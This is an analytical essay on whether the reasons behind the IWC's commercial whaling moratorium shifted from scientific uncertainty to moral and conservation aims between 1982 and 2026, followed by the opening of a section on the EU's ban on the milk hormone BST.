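Resolutions need only a simple majority and are not binding, so three-quarters of the governments could still have set catch limits without an RMS. But adding the RMS to the Schedule also took a three-quarters vote, so the minority that could already block an end to the ban could also block the condition for ending it. The resolution made lifting the ban no harder legally, but in practice it gave governments a reason to vote no without saying whether they objected to whaling itself.

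At the same meeting, the governments created the Southern Ocean Sanctuary in paragraph 7(b) of the Schedule. It prohibits commercial whaling around Antarctica "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales there. Morishita contrasts this with the scientific review promised in 10(e). Even if governments repealed 10(e), the Antarctic would remain closed until a second three-quarters vote removed the sanctuary. The region also had some of the whales for which a catch limit was easiest to defend. Morishita quotes the IWC's own statement that there are several hundred thousand Antarctic minke whales and that they are "clearly not endangered".

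In 2004 the Scientific Committee commissioned outside experts to review the sanctuary. They concluded that it was "not ecologically justified", with vague goals and boundaries that had little apparent rationale. The reviewers wanted a better sanctuary, with measurable goals and a management plan, and one of their complaints was that it did nothing about pollution or climate change. Morishita nevertheless presents their conclusion as a verdict against the ban on Antarctic whaling. A later external review found that the sanctuary was meeting its objective and encouraging research on whales, according to *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024), a report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental negotiations.

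Because the sanctuary is in the Schedule, at least three-quarters of those voting in 1994 must have supported it. No other decision in the table was binding and had that much support. The sanctuary is the clearest case of governments openly adopting a ban that does not depend on the number of whales, but it covers only one ocean.

### Twelve years of talks about inspection

A working group on the RMS began in 1994 with a short list of tasks, and the list grew. The IWC's own history of the talks shows when governments brought further requirements into the negotiations:

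- **1994:** inspectors and observers, and arrangements to keep total catches within the limits.
- **February 2001, Monaco:** the number of international observers, electronic tracking of whaling vessels, deadlines for reporting each whale that crews hunted or killed, a DNA register of all whales killed, checks on the origin of whale products in shops, and a way to pay for it all.
- **October 2002, Cambridge:** reviews of whether countries were complying, restrictions on where whaling could take place, and data on animal welfare.
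- **2004:** a code of conduct for research whaling, which the treaty lets governments authorise outside the commercial limits.

Several of these serve the purpose the governments set out in 1994. For example, an inspector can check whale meat from a market against a DNA register. If it matches no registered animal, it came from a whale that nobody reported. Restrictions on research whaling could also help keep the total catch down. Data on how long whales take to die would not help with this, although Britain had asked for better killing methods before the moratorium began.

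Japanese officials came to regard the additions as a tactic. Morishita says that whenever the whaling side accepted a condition, the other side proposed another. Moronuki, who led fisheries negotiations for Japan's Fisheries Agency, calls the RMS "a big trap" in *The Dawn of the New Whaling*. He says the governments agreed on monitoring and control fairly early, but anti-whaling countries then demanded animal welfare rules and DNA checks in Japan's domestic markets, and wanted whaling countries to pay all the international costs, which would have consumed the profits.

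The IWC's chronology supports only part of this. Welfare data and research whaling did come up late. But at a meeting in February 2001, almost seven years into the talks, governments were still discussing DNA registers and funding, and had not agreed on how many observers there should be or how to track vessels. Morishita also reports, but disputes, the anti-whaling countries' account that the whaling countries resisted international observers and refused to pay for enforcement.

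Henrik Fischer of Denmark, who chaired the IWC, tried to settle all of it at once. He convened a small group from Denmark, Iceland, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United States, and in 2004 circulated a package based on their discussions. For an initial period, perhaps five years, countries could hunt commercially only in their own waters. Boats would generally carry inspectors and observers, but very small ones on short trips would carry tracking devices instead. Each whaling country would keep a DNA register, with outside review. National governments would pay for national controls, and all members might share the international costs. The Schedule would gain a sentence against unnecessary suffering, but governments would supply welfare data voluntarily. Paragraph 10(e) would lapse on a fixed day.

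Some governments thought Fischer's proposal was a good basis for further work. Others objected that its measures on catch checks, welfare, compliance and research whaling were inadequate, that the cost-sharing was wrong, and that it did not deal with sanctuaries. They also objected to any link between adopting the RMS and lifting the moratorium. Unlike the other objections, this one could not have been resolved by stricter inspection. Hammond had pointed out in 1993 that governments could adopt the RMP and keep the ban. Some governments now wanted to be able to do the same with the RMS, including its inspectors.

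The members agreed by consensus to aim for a finished text by the 2005 meeting in Ulsan, South Korea, but the working group could not produce one. Japan then put forward its own version, which included an end to the moratorium, and lost the vote 23 to 29, with 5 abstentions. The proposal needed a supermajority of 39 of the 52 votes cast, but it would have failed even under a simple majority rule.

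The governments then voted on how to continue. Denmark and South Korea's plan lost by 2 votes to 26. A plan by Germany, Ireland and South Africa passed by 25 to 3, with 28 governments abstaining. At a meeting in Cambridge early in 2006, the working group postponed any further joint work, and in June it confirmed that the talks were at an impasse. Some members insisted that a code of conduct for research whaling be binding, while others would accept only a treaty change that phased out research whaling altogether. The group also had a paper on ways to enforce the rules, a subject much closer to its original task, but did not discuss it.

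### A majority against the moratorium

At that same June meeting, in St Kitts and Nevis, the two sides were almost equal in number, and the Commission adopted the pro-whaling St Kitts and Nevis Declaration by a majority of one. The declaration stated that the moratorium "was clearly intended as a temporary measure" and was no longer necessary, and that opposing sustainable whaling regardless of the state of the stocks was contrary to the purpose of the treaty. Some anti-whaling governments called the declaration invalid because Iceland had voted for it. They did not recognise the membership of Iceland, which had left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium.

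The declaration did not change the Schedule. At the same meeting, members voted down Japan's proposals to let coastal communities take 150 minke whales a year and to abolish the Southern Ocean Sanctuary. For a short time, the IWC's official position was that its own ban was unnecessary. But lifting the ban required three-quarters of the votes, and the declaration had far fewer, so opponents of whaling could keep it in force without persuading a majority that it was still needed.

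The near-tie persuaded both sides to negotiate. After more than two years of talks, the chair and vice-chair put a compromise to the 2010 meeting in Agadir, Morocco. For ten years the IWC would accept and supervise the whaling that Japan, Norway and Iceland were already doing, and in return those countries would catch substantially fewer whales. Paragraph 10(e) would stay in the Schedule unchanged.

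Morishita thinks anyone who wanted fewer whales killed should have taken the offer. He blames its failure on campaign groups that told the public it would end the moratorium, and on governments that faced no political penalty at home for opposing whaling. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives a less one-sided account, in which governments also disagreed about sanctuaries, trade and subsistence hunting, and Japan said a main obstacle was the demand that it give up whaling in the Antarctic. Opponents may have wanted fewer catches but still thought that officially approving whaling for ten years, partly inside a sanctuary, was too much to concede.

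In 2014 Japan made a much smaller request, for a quota of 17 minke whales for its coastal boats. Moronuki says that Japan calculated the figure with the RMP, cautiously assuming five separate stocks along its coast, and that it also offered surveillance and DNA tracing. The proposal failed. According to Moronuki, opponents said that they were against whaling, that the moratorium must stay, or that whales should be protected. One country objected that Japan had not completed the full process for calculating a catch limit. When Japan asked whether that country would support the quota once the process was complete, it replied that it opposed any whaling. Japan repeated the question in writing after the meeting and got the same kinds of answers.

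This is close to an ideal test of whether a scientific objection affects a country's position, because someone offered to meet the objection and the answer stayed the same. However, the account comes from the losing side's negotiator, who does not name the country. There was also a wider reason for distrust that year, because the International Court of Justice had just ruled against Japan's research whaling in the Antarctic, finding that its scientific aims did not justify the number of whales killed.

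### Florianópolis and Japan's departure

Japan concluded that the two sides would never agree about whaling and proposed that they stop trying. Its plan for the 2018 meeting, which Morishita chaired in Florianópolis, Brazil, would have created a Sustainable Whaling Committee alongside the existing Conservation Committee. If either committee reached consensus, the full Commission could adopt its recommendation by a simple majority. Each side would in effect have let the other pass measures it disliked. Brazil proposed a different future for the IWC in the Florianópolis Declaration. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates debated the two proposals together and made more than 30 statements on Brazil's.

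The meeting voted Japan's plan down and adopted the declaration by 40 votes to 27, according to the news site The Canary. In Moronuki's summary, the governments declared that the IWC had evolved to protect whales, that maintaining the moratorium was important, and that research no longer required killing whales. The reason in this summary is what the governments now saw as the IWC's purpose, not uncertainty about safe catches. The declaration was non-binding, and its share of the vote, about 60 per cent, was enough to adopt it but not to change the Schedule.

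Japan gave notice on 26 December 2018 that it would leave the IWC, and its membership ended on 30 June 2019. Five small boats sailed from the port of Kushiro the next day and caught two minke whales. The government said it had left in order to use whales sustainably on the basis of scientific evidence. It confined commercial whaling to Japan's own waters, gave up hunting in the Antarctic, and based its quotas on the RMP, the procedure that the IWC had accepted in 1994 but never put into use.

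### Lima

At the IWC's September 2024 meeting in Lima, the European Union proposed a resolution on commercial whaling. *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, a statement by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), attributes the proposal to a "recent and significant expansion" of whaling by Japan, and to whaling by Norway and Iceland at levels "less conservative" than the IWC had accepted as sustainable. Japan had also resumed hunting fin whales in the North Pacific. The British delegation asked the scientists for an update on that population, last assessed in 1975, and learned that it was not on their priority list.

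The resolution passed by 37 votes to 12, with 8 abstentions. In it, governments agreed that the moratorium was still necessary so that whales could "fully recover" and marine ecosystems could function properly, and supported it as a precaution against growing direct and indirect threats to whales from human activity. Full recovery is a higher standard than the RMP sets, since the RMP allows some catches from a stock well below its original size. Threats such as ship strikes and fishing nets are a separate issue from how many whales whalers could safely take, although stocks would be better able to withstand them with fewer deaths from whaling.

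Concern about safe catches remained, however. The same resolution urged all countries, members or not, to send their catch limit calculations to the Scientific Committee at least every six years, and before hunting a new species or in a new area. Governments kept the ban on commercial whaling while asking whalers outside their control to accept the kind of scientific check that the RMP was meant to provide.

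Thirty-seven votes out of 49 is also just over three-quarters. With Japan gone, the governments that wanted to keep the moratorium were close to the majority needed to write new reasons into the Schedule, if all of them were willing to do so. At the same meeting, a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which did require a change to the Schedule, received 40 votes to 14, one vote short of the three-quarters majority it needed.

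Antigua and Barbuda, which had voted for the moratorium in 1982 on the ground that cruelty was the overriding concern, now led the effort to end it. It had submitted the IWC's *Draft Resolution for the Implementation of a Conservation and Management Program* (2022), whose full title includes "the lifting of the moratorium" as an aim, and it brought a similar text to Lima. Its delegate argued that whale stocks were robust, that the moratorium was meant to be temporary, and that the IWC had never completed the promised review. The EU, Australia, Britain, the United States and others replied that the IWC was short of money, that few people wanted whale meat, and that whales and marine biodiversity faced growing threats. Australia added that long debates had "led nowhere". Antigua and Barbuda withdrew the proposal. The Caribbean Times reported that its commissioner, Daven Joseph, told the meeting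 that talks would continue and that he aimed to bring a new proposal in 2026.

### Hobart

The new draft appeared on 31 July 2026. OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution*, a statement by a marine conservation group, describes it as almost identical in substance to the earlier ones, though its title now referred to "sustainable use" and no longer mentioned the moratorium. The draft proposed a task force to consider reviving the IWC's mechanism for calculating commercial quotas. Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored it.

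OceanCare questioned why a country that had never hunted whales commercially would want this, and pointed to Japanese aid. When Joseph was asked about such a connection in 2024, he had cited more than $200 million over two decades and replied, "Is that wrong?" A poll for a local ocean trust found that 64 per cent of Antigua and Barbuda's residents opposed commercial whaling. Whether the sponsors' argument about the moratorium was correct does not depend on their motives, just as the need for a moratorium did not depend on how anti-whaling members were recruited before 1982.

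The governments met in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October, forty years after the ban took effect. Most of their business had little to do with whaling quotas. *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* (Kämmerer, 2026), a diary from the meeting for the German campaign group Pro Wildlife, lists six draft resolutions. Four were meant to protect whales and dolphins from threats including ship strikes and fishing. One marked the treaty's eightieth anniversary, and only Antigua and Barbuda's concerned the use of whales.

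That proposal did not reach a vote because Grenada, which had not sponsored it, withdrew it on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026). The proposed South Atlantic sanctuary also failed again. OceanCare's statement on the outcome, *IWC70*, credited the withdrawal to strong opposition from many members. The group's managing director, Fabienne McLellan, took the recovery of at least some whale populations as proof that the moratorium had worked, and said that the worsening state of the oceans called for more protection. Antigua and Barbuda had used the recovery of whales to argue for reopening the hunt. Without a vote, governments did not have to choose between these views, and the catch limits stayed at zero.

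## Whether the reasons for the whaling ban changed, and whether that was legitimate

In the resolution they adopted in Lima in 2024, governments defended the whaling ban with arguments that are not in paragraph 10(e). Writers on whaling explain the difference in four ways. Some say that opponents of whaling changed the conditions for lifting the ban after the original ones were addressed, and others say that the whaling industry never earned enough trust for governments to lift it. The moral objections may also have been there from the start, or the IWC may have changed its purpose and been entitled to do so. Each explanation can be true of some governments but not others.

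### Moved goalposts

Morishita and Goodman (2005) make the fullest case for this charge in *Role and Problems of the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission*. Both worked for the whaling side, Morishita at Japan's Fisheries Agency and Goodman at the institute that runs Japan's research hunts. They start from the main argument for the ban in 1982, that too little was known about whale stocks or the effects of further catches. More than twenty years later the ban was still in force, although the RMP was designed to cope with that lack of knowledge. They quote the American fisheries scientist William Aron, who thought the real objection to the IWC's old procedure was less its data than that it allowed whaling, and that the same objection applied to the RMP.

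Morishita and Goodman also accuse scientists on the committee of stalling. Trials to test how North Pacific minke whales might divide into stocks took more than ten years. In 2003 the committee treated several possible divisions as equally plausible, although Morishita and Goodman say the data supported only one. Most members then recommended a version of the RMP that allowed a catch of about 135 whales, nearly all of them offshore, beyond the traditional range of Japan's coastal whalers. Morishita and Goodman call the decision "anti-science" because, they argue, the RMP would have corrected a wrong guess about the stocks as new data came in.

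This example is weaker than they suggest. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission*, a policy paper written after the IWC's 2008 meeting, points out that coastal whalers could not avoid the critically endangered J stock of minke whales, because nobody can tell its members from other minkes at sea. The trials are meant to guard against such mix-ups.

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, provides a better example. According to Morishita, its secretariat found in 2000 that Antarctic minke whales did not meet the biological criteria for a full trade ban, but recommended keeping the ban because the IWC still had its moratorium. The British paper argues that ending the moratorium would put pressure on CITES to loosen its restrictions. Each ban had become a reason for keeping the other, and neither argument depends on the number of whales.

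Aron, Burke and Freeman (2000), in an earlier article also called *The whaling issue*, describe a simpler split between governments that supported whaling under scientific rules and governments that rejected all commercial whaling, even where scientists found that a stock could sustain it. Aron and his coauthors thought this disagreement had brought the IWC to the verge of extinction.

The charge that anti-whaling countries were stalling carries more weight when an opponent of whaling makes it. In *Delay and dishonesty in defence of the whales*, published in The Independent, Schoon (1992) wrote that whalers could kill a few hundred minke whales, perhaps a few thousand, without seriously reducing their numbers. He still wanted the ban to stay, because nobody can guarantee a quick death for such a large animal at sea, and because people had already driven most of the biggest species close to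 extinction. He thought anti-whaling countries had every right to press that view on Japan, Iceland and Norway, but he wanted them to admit that their objections were moral and have "an open, honest fight" instead of using the IWC's unfinished business to delay.

Schoon's own article contains much of the answer to his argument. In July 1992, when the scientists had agreed on the catch limit algorithm, he reported that opponents were already asking for international inspectors on whaling ships, and that Britain would not accept commercial whaling until somebody devised a more humane way to kill whales. Opponents had therefore made both demands publicly before the scientists finished the RMP. Paragraph 10(e) also required governments only to consider new catch limits. The charge of moving the goalposts is stronger against the requirements that governments added to the RMS talks from 2001 onwards.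 The charge of dishonesty is strongest against the commissioners in Kyoto who claimed that the science was inadequate, if Hammond described them fairly.

After Hammond resigned, Taylor defended those commissioners in *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a letter to The Independent, asking whether adopting the RMP would not have been just as political as rejecting it. It would have been, but Hammond's complaint was that people had presented political reasons as scientific ones. Taylor argued more convincingly that outside scientists could hardly understand the RMP, and that many commissioners did not share its authors' confidence in it. Schoon had guessed that fewer than 20 people in the world fully understood the algorithm. A commissioner might honestly hesitate to rely on something so obscure, although governments appoint expert committees to deal with this difficulty.

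### A question of trust

Clapham and colleagues, who had inside knowledge of the Scientific Committee, wrote their article in reply to Morishita. They accept that some whales are abundant. They say many opponents of whaling doubt that the industry would regulate itself or assess whale stocks honestly, and they think this is reason enough to distrust it without appealing to ethics.

They have a good deal of evidence. Soviet fleets illegally killed well over 100,000 whales between 1947 and 1973, and almost wiped out the right whales of the eastern North Pacific. In the 1971/72 season, Japanese inspectors aboard at least one Soviet factory ship failed to report that the Soviet Union had exceeded its sperm whale quota. Japanese coastal whalers falsified their own catches of sperm and Bryde's whales, and did so for Bryde's whales until at least 1987, the year after the moratorium took effect.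 Japan and Norway both keep DNA registers of legally killed whales, but refused to let independent outsiders check them.

Clapham and colleagues also doubt that the whaling countries meant to respect the RMP. Norway announced that it would change the procedure because it was "too conservative" and gave catches that were "inappropriately small". According to the British paper, Norway has twice used a less cautious setting than the IWC agreed. Japan planned research catches of Antarctic humpback and fin whales from populations that scientists generally believed were under 54 per cent of their original size, the level below which the RMP allows no catch.

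The dates matter here, because governments cannot have acted on information they did not have.

| What became known | When |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union had concealed large catches | By the IWC's 1994 meeting, with detailed figures published in 1995 and 1998 |
| Norway's count of minke whales in the north-east Atlantic was in doubt | 1994, and in 1995 the Scientific Committee had no valid estimate |
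| Japanese coastal whalers had falsified catch records | 1999 and 2002 |
| The committee's count of Antarctic minke whales was no longer appropriate | 2000 |
| Whaling countries would not accept outside control of their DNA registers | During the RMS talks, where registers came up in 2001 |
| Norway intended to change the RMP | 2004, with details in 2006 |

All of this came out after the Kyoto meeting of May 1993, so it doesn't explain why governments did not adopt the RMP there. Older facts might explain it. Whalers had hunted several species almost to extinction, and the IWC had no international observer scheme until 1971. Opponents were already asking for inspectors in 1992, and what they learned in the following years gave them much stronger evidence for their concern.

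The disclosures did not show that the RMP was faulty. If whalers once killed more whales than they reported, the original stock was larger than the records imply, and today's stock is more depleted. The committee had tested for this by doubling the past catches in some of its trials. Clapham and colleagues trace the moratorium to a 1981 statement by some of the committee's scientists, who thought every stock assessment too uncertain and proposed "management regimes, including a cessation of whaling if necessary", that would reduce the risk. The RMP is such a regime, so on Clapham and colleagues' own account of why the ban began, only inspection remained to be settled.

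In December 1997 Peter Bridgewater, Australia's retiring commissioner, told a committee of the Australian Parliament that he saw two possible futures for the IWC. Either the whaling countries would leave, or governments would complete the RMS and "it will not lead to the ending of the moratorium". He had chaired the IWC for much of the previous three years, and he described the majority for the ban as "absolutely solid". He added that Australia had made clear that it thought the RMS talks could advance the cause of whaling. If cheating had been Australia's only worry, it would have wanted the talks to succeed, because strict enough inspection would have removed that worry.

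At the IWC's meeting in Monaco in October 1997, Ireland proposed completing the RMS and lifting the moratorium for coastal whaling in national waters, subject to international observers, tracing of whale meat, humane killing standards and a ban on international trade. In return, whaling on the high seas would end and research whaling would be phased out. Ireland pointed out that whaling outside the IWC's control had grown from 383 whales in 1992 to 1,043 in 1997, despite the moratorium. Ireland's position fits the argument from trust fairly well, but Australia's does not.

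### Whether anyone knew how many whales there were

Problems emerged with two of the most important whale counts after the scientists had finished the RMP. In 1994 members questioned Norway's estimate for minke whales in the north-east Atlantic, which the Scientific Committee had endorsed. A year later the committee could not resolve the dispute and concluded that it had no valid estimate, the British fisheries minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1995). Norway had started its whaling season four weeks before the meeting, and it carried out a new survey that year.

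The Antarctic dispute lasted much longer. In 1990 the committee agreed on 760,000 minke whales, a figure Japan often cited. In 2000 it decided this number was no longer appropriate because later surveys were finding far fewer whales. Some analyses put the population as low as 268,000. The committee's chair, Judith Zeh, told governments in July 2001 that the committee could not give an accurate estimate, according to Scoop's *IWC Calls For More Research To Confirm Minke Nos* (2001). Several years later, Clapham and colleagues thought either the whales had declined at an unprecedented rate or the surveys were fundamentally unreliable.

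The committee settled the matter in 2012, when it agreed on about 720,000 whales for the surveys of 1985/86 to 1990/91 and 515,000 for those from the early 1990s to 2003/04, according to the International Whaling Commission's *IWC64 Press Release*. The original figure had therefore been only about 6 per cent too high for roughly the same period. The later estimate is more than a quarter below the earlier one, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 361,000 to 733,000, so the surveys do not establish that the population fell. The Institute of Cetacean Research, in *Whale Research Body Welcomes New Abundance Estimate for Antarctic Minke Whales*, took the new number as proof that the whales could support a sizeable yearly hunt. They probably could, but for twelve years governments had no agreed number, and someone who refused an Antarctic quota in 2005 on scientific grounds had the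 committee's support.

These disputes affected particular stocks, whereas paragraph 10(e) covers every stock. When the committee withdraws a count, the original reason for the moratorium applies again, but only to the stock concerned. The committee did not withdraw the RMP itself, and both disputes began after governments met in Kyoto.

### Objections older than the ban

Morishita and Goodman agree with the political scientist Michael Heazle that science had "never been the real issue" at the IWC. If that is right, it undermines the charge that opponents of whaling changed their reasons when the scientists finished their work. Opponents who never cared much about the science would have had the same reasons all along, and either concealed them or stated them somewhere other than in the Schedule.

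Australia stated its reasons for opposing whaling early and publicly. In 1978 its last whaling station, at Albany in Western Australia, was still taking around 600 sperm whales a year. Malcolm Fraser's government appointed Sir Sydney Frost, a former chief justice of Papua New Guinea, to recommend how Australia could best conserve all species of whales, according to Fraser's announcement in the archive PM Transcripts. The Australian Antarctic Division's *25 years of whale protection in Australia* reports that Frost heard from 101 organisations and 73 individuals and consulted 28 foreign experts. The station's owners decided to close it before he had finished. That December, Fraser released Frost's main conclusion, that Australia should stop whaling and oppose it internationally (Fraser 1978, *Report of Inquiry into Whales and Whaling*).

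Frost had been asked about conservation, and he answered partly on moral grounds. Project Syndicate's *Hypocrisy on the High Seas*, a commentary against whaling, quotes him calling the killing methods "most horrible" and raising the "real possibility" that whales are highly intelligent. The government accepted his advice and said in a 1979 statement, also in PM Transcripts, that it would press for the extension of an existing partial moratorium to all species and for its "long-term continuation". The only whale still outside that moratorium was the minke, which the statement describes as small and populous. Three years before the vote in Brighton, Australia was asking to protect a whale it knew to be plentiful.

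Australia's policy had changed little by the 1990s. In September 1996, a new government set up a task force to review the country's position on whaling. The task force's chairman, Chris Puplick, told the Australian Parliament that government policy was to push harder for a global whale sanctuary and a permanent international ban. The task force reported in May 1997, a few months before Bridgewater predicted that a completed RMS would not end the moratorium. By then Australia had wanted a lasting ban for nearly twenty years, and there is no sign that its support ever depended on the state of the science.

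Britain's record is harder to interpret. Before 1982 its delegates had said that whaling might resume if stocks and killing methods justified it. In 1995 the minister told Parliament that Britain had "consistently argued" for humane killing, and described its efforts to stop whalers from using electric lances on wounded whales. The 2008 paper goes much further, opposing all whaling except limited subsistence hunts. It maintains that "there is no humane way to kill a whale at sea", so whalers could no longer meet Britain's objection to their killing methods by improving them.

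Britain may have learned more in the meantime about how whales die. Garner (2011), in *Animal Welfare, Ethics and the Work of the International Whaling Commission*, cites Japanese government data showing that up to 60 per cent of minke whales in research hunts did not die instantly. But Britain gives many other reasons in its paper. It argues that a living whale is worth more than a dead one because of tourism, and that climate change makes it doubtful whether anyone can justify hunting whales. It objects that the RMP's 54 per cent threshold is too low, then asks the IWC to adopt the RMP with that threshold unchanged. It also states that the conditions for lifting the moratorium have not yet been met, but does not make clear what it would do if they were.

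The best reply to all this is that the measure the IWC adopted differed from what some governments wanted. Morishita and Goodman (2011) conclude in *The IWC moratorium on commercial whaling was not a value judgment* that the Commission's documents, "with only few exceptions", present the ban as a temporary response to scientific uncertainty. Moral opponents of whaling needed the votes of governments such as Spain, which called the measure a temporary interruption, so it seems unfair to let those opponents claim afterwards that their private purpose was the ban's real purpose.

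Nine of the 32 governments that voted yes or no in 1982 would have been enough to keep the ban in a repeat vote. If nine of the 25 supporters already opposed whaling whatever the scientists found, the ban never depended on the science. By the end of the Brighton meeting, at least five supporters had stated moral objections or asked for an end to commercial whaling: Australia, Antigua and Barbuda, Britain, St Lucia and Seychelles. That count is generous, since Britain had left room for whaling to resume, and St Lucia and Seychelles denied that they were proposing a total ban. The debates quoted by Morishita and the American staff report don't show whether four more supporters opposed whaling whatever the scientists found.

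### A treaty body that changed its purpose

Even if the reasons for the ban did change, the whaling treaty gives governments room to change their minds about what is acceptable. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), its judgment against Japan's research hunts, the International Court of Justice said that the IWC's power to amend the Schedule had made the treaty "an evolving instrument". Britain had made a similar argument in 2008. It accepted that the treaty's makers wanted to support a whaling industry, but thought that the world had changed and that the treaty must change too.

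Garner defends one such change on philosophical grounds. The IWC traditionally treated whales as a resource, so their suffering mattered only if it mattered to people. He argues that very few philosophers still hold this view of animals, and that most developed countries have laws against causing animals unnecessary suffering. Japan, Norway and Iceland all belong to the World Organisation for Animal Health, which adopted standards for humane slaughter in 2005. Garner finds it inconsistent and morally objectionable for whaling countries to accept such principles elsewhere but insist that the IWC ignore them.

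On the welfare view, people have to weigh a whale's suffering against the human benefit. He thinks whaling fails that test, though a quicker death or a more pressing human need could change the result. A welfare objection can therefore, in principle, yield a condition for lifting a temporary ban, while a right to life cannot because it would rule out even a painless kill. Dewey (2007), in *Calling off the Hunt*, also defends the moratorium on moral grounds, out of concern for "whales as whales".

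The treaty's preamble counts against all this. It sets out to conserve whale stocks "and thus make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry", and nobody has amended it. The court read the preamble as combining conservation with sustainable exploitation, and held that amendments to the Schedule may favour either aim but "cannot alter" the treaty's "object and purpose". It declined to say which whaling policy was right. The British paper quotes the same sentence of the preamble as part of its vision for a reformed IWC, but ends the quotation before the words about the whaling industry. Elsewhere it suggests that whale watching is now the largest part of the industry based on whales. That is true in terms of money, but nobody in 1946 meant whale watching by "the whaling industry".

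Australia had cited 40 IWC resolutions as evidence that the treaty had become more concerned with conservation. One of the judges, Christopher Greenwood (2014), noted in *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* that only ten of them had passed by consensus, the last in 1994. The other thirty had gone to a vote, and some passed by margins as narrow as 24 to 20 or 30 to 27. Such votes, he wrote, demonstrate "the absence of any agreement". He thought it would destroy the treaty's balance to let a simple majority bring in "through the back door" what governments could not get into the Schedule. By that standard, the Florianópolis Declaration of 2018 did not change the treaty's purpose either.

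Keeping the ban does not necessarily break the treaty, although the St Kitts and Nevis Declaration came close to saying so in 2006. In *"Normalizing" the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, Bowman (2008) reads the declaration as accusing opponents of whaling of frustrating the treaty's purpose, not of breaking a specific rule. He considers this a serious charge that would be hard to prove. Lawyers disagree about whether frustrating a treaty's purpose is a breach, and under the treaty the IWC "may" amend the Schedule but has no duty to. Bowman does think that members must consider even non-binding resolutions in good faith. Greenwood adds that the ban legally bound Japan whether or not it had a sound scientific basis, and whether or not American pressure had made Japan withdraw its objection, as Japan maintained.

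Governments could therefore lawfully vote against whaling for reasons the treaty does not mention, but they could not make those reasons the treaty's purpose by majority vote. According to the British paper, rewriting the treaty would have required unanimous agreement, and so the consent of the whaling countries.

### What counts as drift

Scientific uncertainty was a recorded reason for the ban in 1982, and in 1993 the Scientific Committee found that it had finished the method meant to deal with that uncertainty. It is harder to establish whether the ban then came to depend on other reasons. Governments never completed the RMS, so any of them could still say that whalers might exceed their limits, a concern that belongs to the ban's original purpose. Bridgewater's forecast is good evidence that other reasons would have been enough to keep the ban in 1997, but it does not show that the ban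 would have ended without them.

The motives behind the Kyoto vote remain disputed. If Hammond is right, some commissioners probably used science as an excuse, but others may have wanted an inspection scheme before they adopted anything. Nobody tested this by offering them a scheme they could accept. The slow work on North Pacific minke whales can also be interpreted either way, as can Britain's shift from demanding better killing methods to claiming that none could be good enough.

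Other parts of the record show governments learning from new evidence that supported the old worry about whether catches were safe. They had better grounds for demanding inspection in 1994 than in 1993, because by then they knew about the Soviet catches, and the Japanese falsifications strengthened the case further. The committee's withdrawal of its whale counts was a sound reason to refuse quotas in the north-east Atlantic in 1995 and in the Antarctic between 2000 and 2012.

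Governments openly adopted the Southern Ocean Sanctuary as a new ban, and the treaty expressly allows them to create sanctuaries, so it is neither drift nor learning. Australia's position isn't drift either, because it wanted a long-term ban before the moratorium was adopted.

The case that the reasons for the worldwide ban drifted becomes strong after 2006. Governments had stopped their joint work on the RMS, so the ban was no longer in place pending its completion. In 2018, 40 of the 67 governments that voted on the Florianópolis Declaration endorsed the view that the IWC's role had evolved towards protecting whales. Seventeen votes out of 67 would have been enough to keep the ban. The reasons would be unchanged only if seventeen governments would have voted to keep it solely because of inspection or uncertain whale counts. That is possible but seems unlikely, because the declaration, at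 least in Moronuki's summary, relies on neither.

The reasons for a ban can change in this way without dishonesty. The majority in 2018 said openly what it wanted, as Schoon had asked its predecessors to do in 1992. It lacked the three-quarters of the votes needed to write its reasons into the Schedule, but the Schedule already contained the zero catch limits.

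## The European ban on the milk hormone BST, 1990 to 1999

In 1990 the European Community (part of the EU from 1993) banned BST, a hormone given to dairy cows, for eight months. Unlike the whaling ban, which had no expiry date, this ban had to be renewed to stay in force. The Community's governments extended it four times and made it permanent in 1999, and the reasons they gave for these decisions changed over time.

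Bovine somatotropin (BST) is a growth hormone that cows produce naturally. In the 1980s companies learned to make it in quantity with recombinant DNA technology. Farmers inject it into their cows every two weeks to get more milk. *The Future of Bovine Somatotropin in the European Union* (van Berkum, Bijman and colleagues, 1996) reports forecasts of an increase of about 10 to 15 per cent. BST doesn't treat any illness, but European law classed it as a veterinary medicine, so its makers had to demonstrate its quality (meaning that they could produce it to a reliable standard), safety and efficacy. These tests did not include whether more milk was needed, and in the late 1980s the Community already had a large dairy surplus and quotas to limit production.

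### Six decisions and their reasons

A European legal act opens with recitals, in which the lawmakers explain why they are adopting it. For BST, the lawmakers were national ministers voting in the Council on proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

| Adopted | Ban to last until | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 1990 | 31 December 1990 | The effects of BST were not clear enough |
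| 4 February 1991 | 31 December 1991 | The studies needed more time |
| 10 February 1992 | 31 December 1993 | Research was incomplete, especially on cows' health and welfare, and ministers had to consider other policies |
| December 1993 | 31 December 1994 | Ministers wanted to consider a long-term ban and watch what happened in the United States |
| December 1994 | 31 December 1999 | BST would upset farm policy and put off consumers |
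| 17 December 1999 | No end date | BST harms cows' health and welfare |

The original reason for the ban was vague. The Council of the European Communities restated it in its *Council Decision of 4 February 1991 amending Decision 90/218/EEC* (1991), writing that the "effects and consequences" of giving BST to cows had not been sufficiently clear. The ministers did not specify which effects. The phrase could cover udder infections, if the injections cause them, as well as the closure of small farms that cannot compete with larger neighbours who use BST. The stated condition was therefore further study, with no agreement on what the studies had to cover.

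The 1990 ban applied only to giving BST to cows. In 1991 the ministers also told governments not to authorise its sale, "notwithstanding the scientific and technical examination of applications" under Community law. A company could still put its product through the three tests, but could not sell it even if it passed. The ministers adopted the ban under their powers over farm policy, so they did not need to change the rules on medicines.

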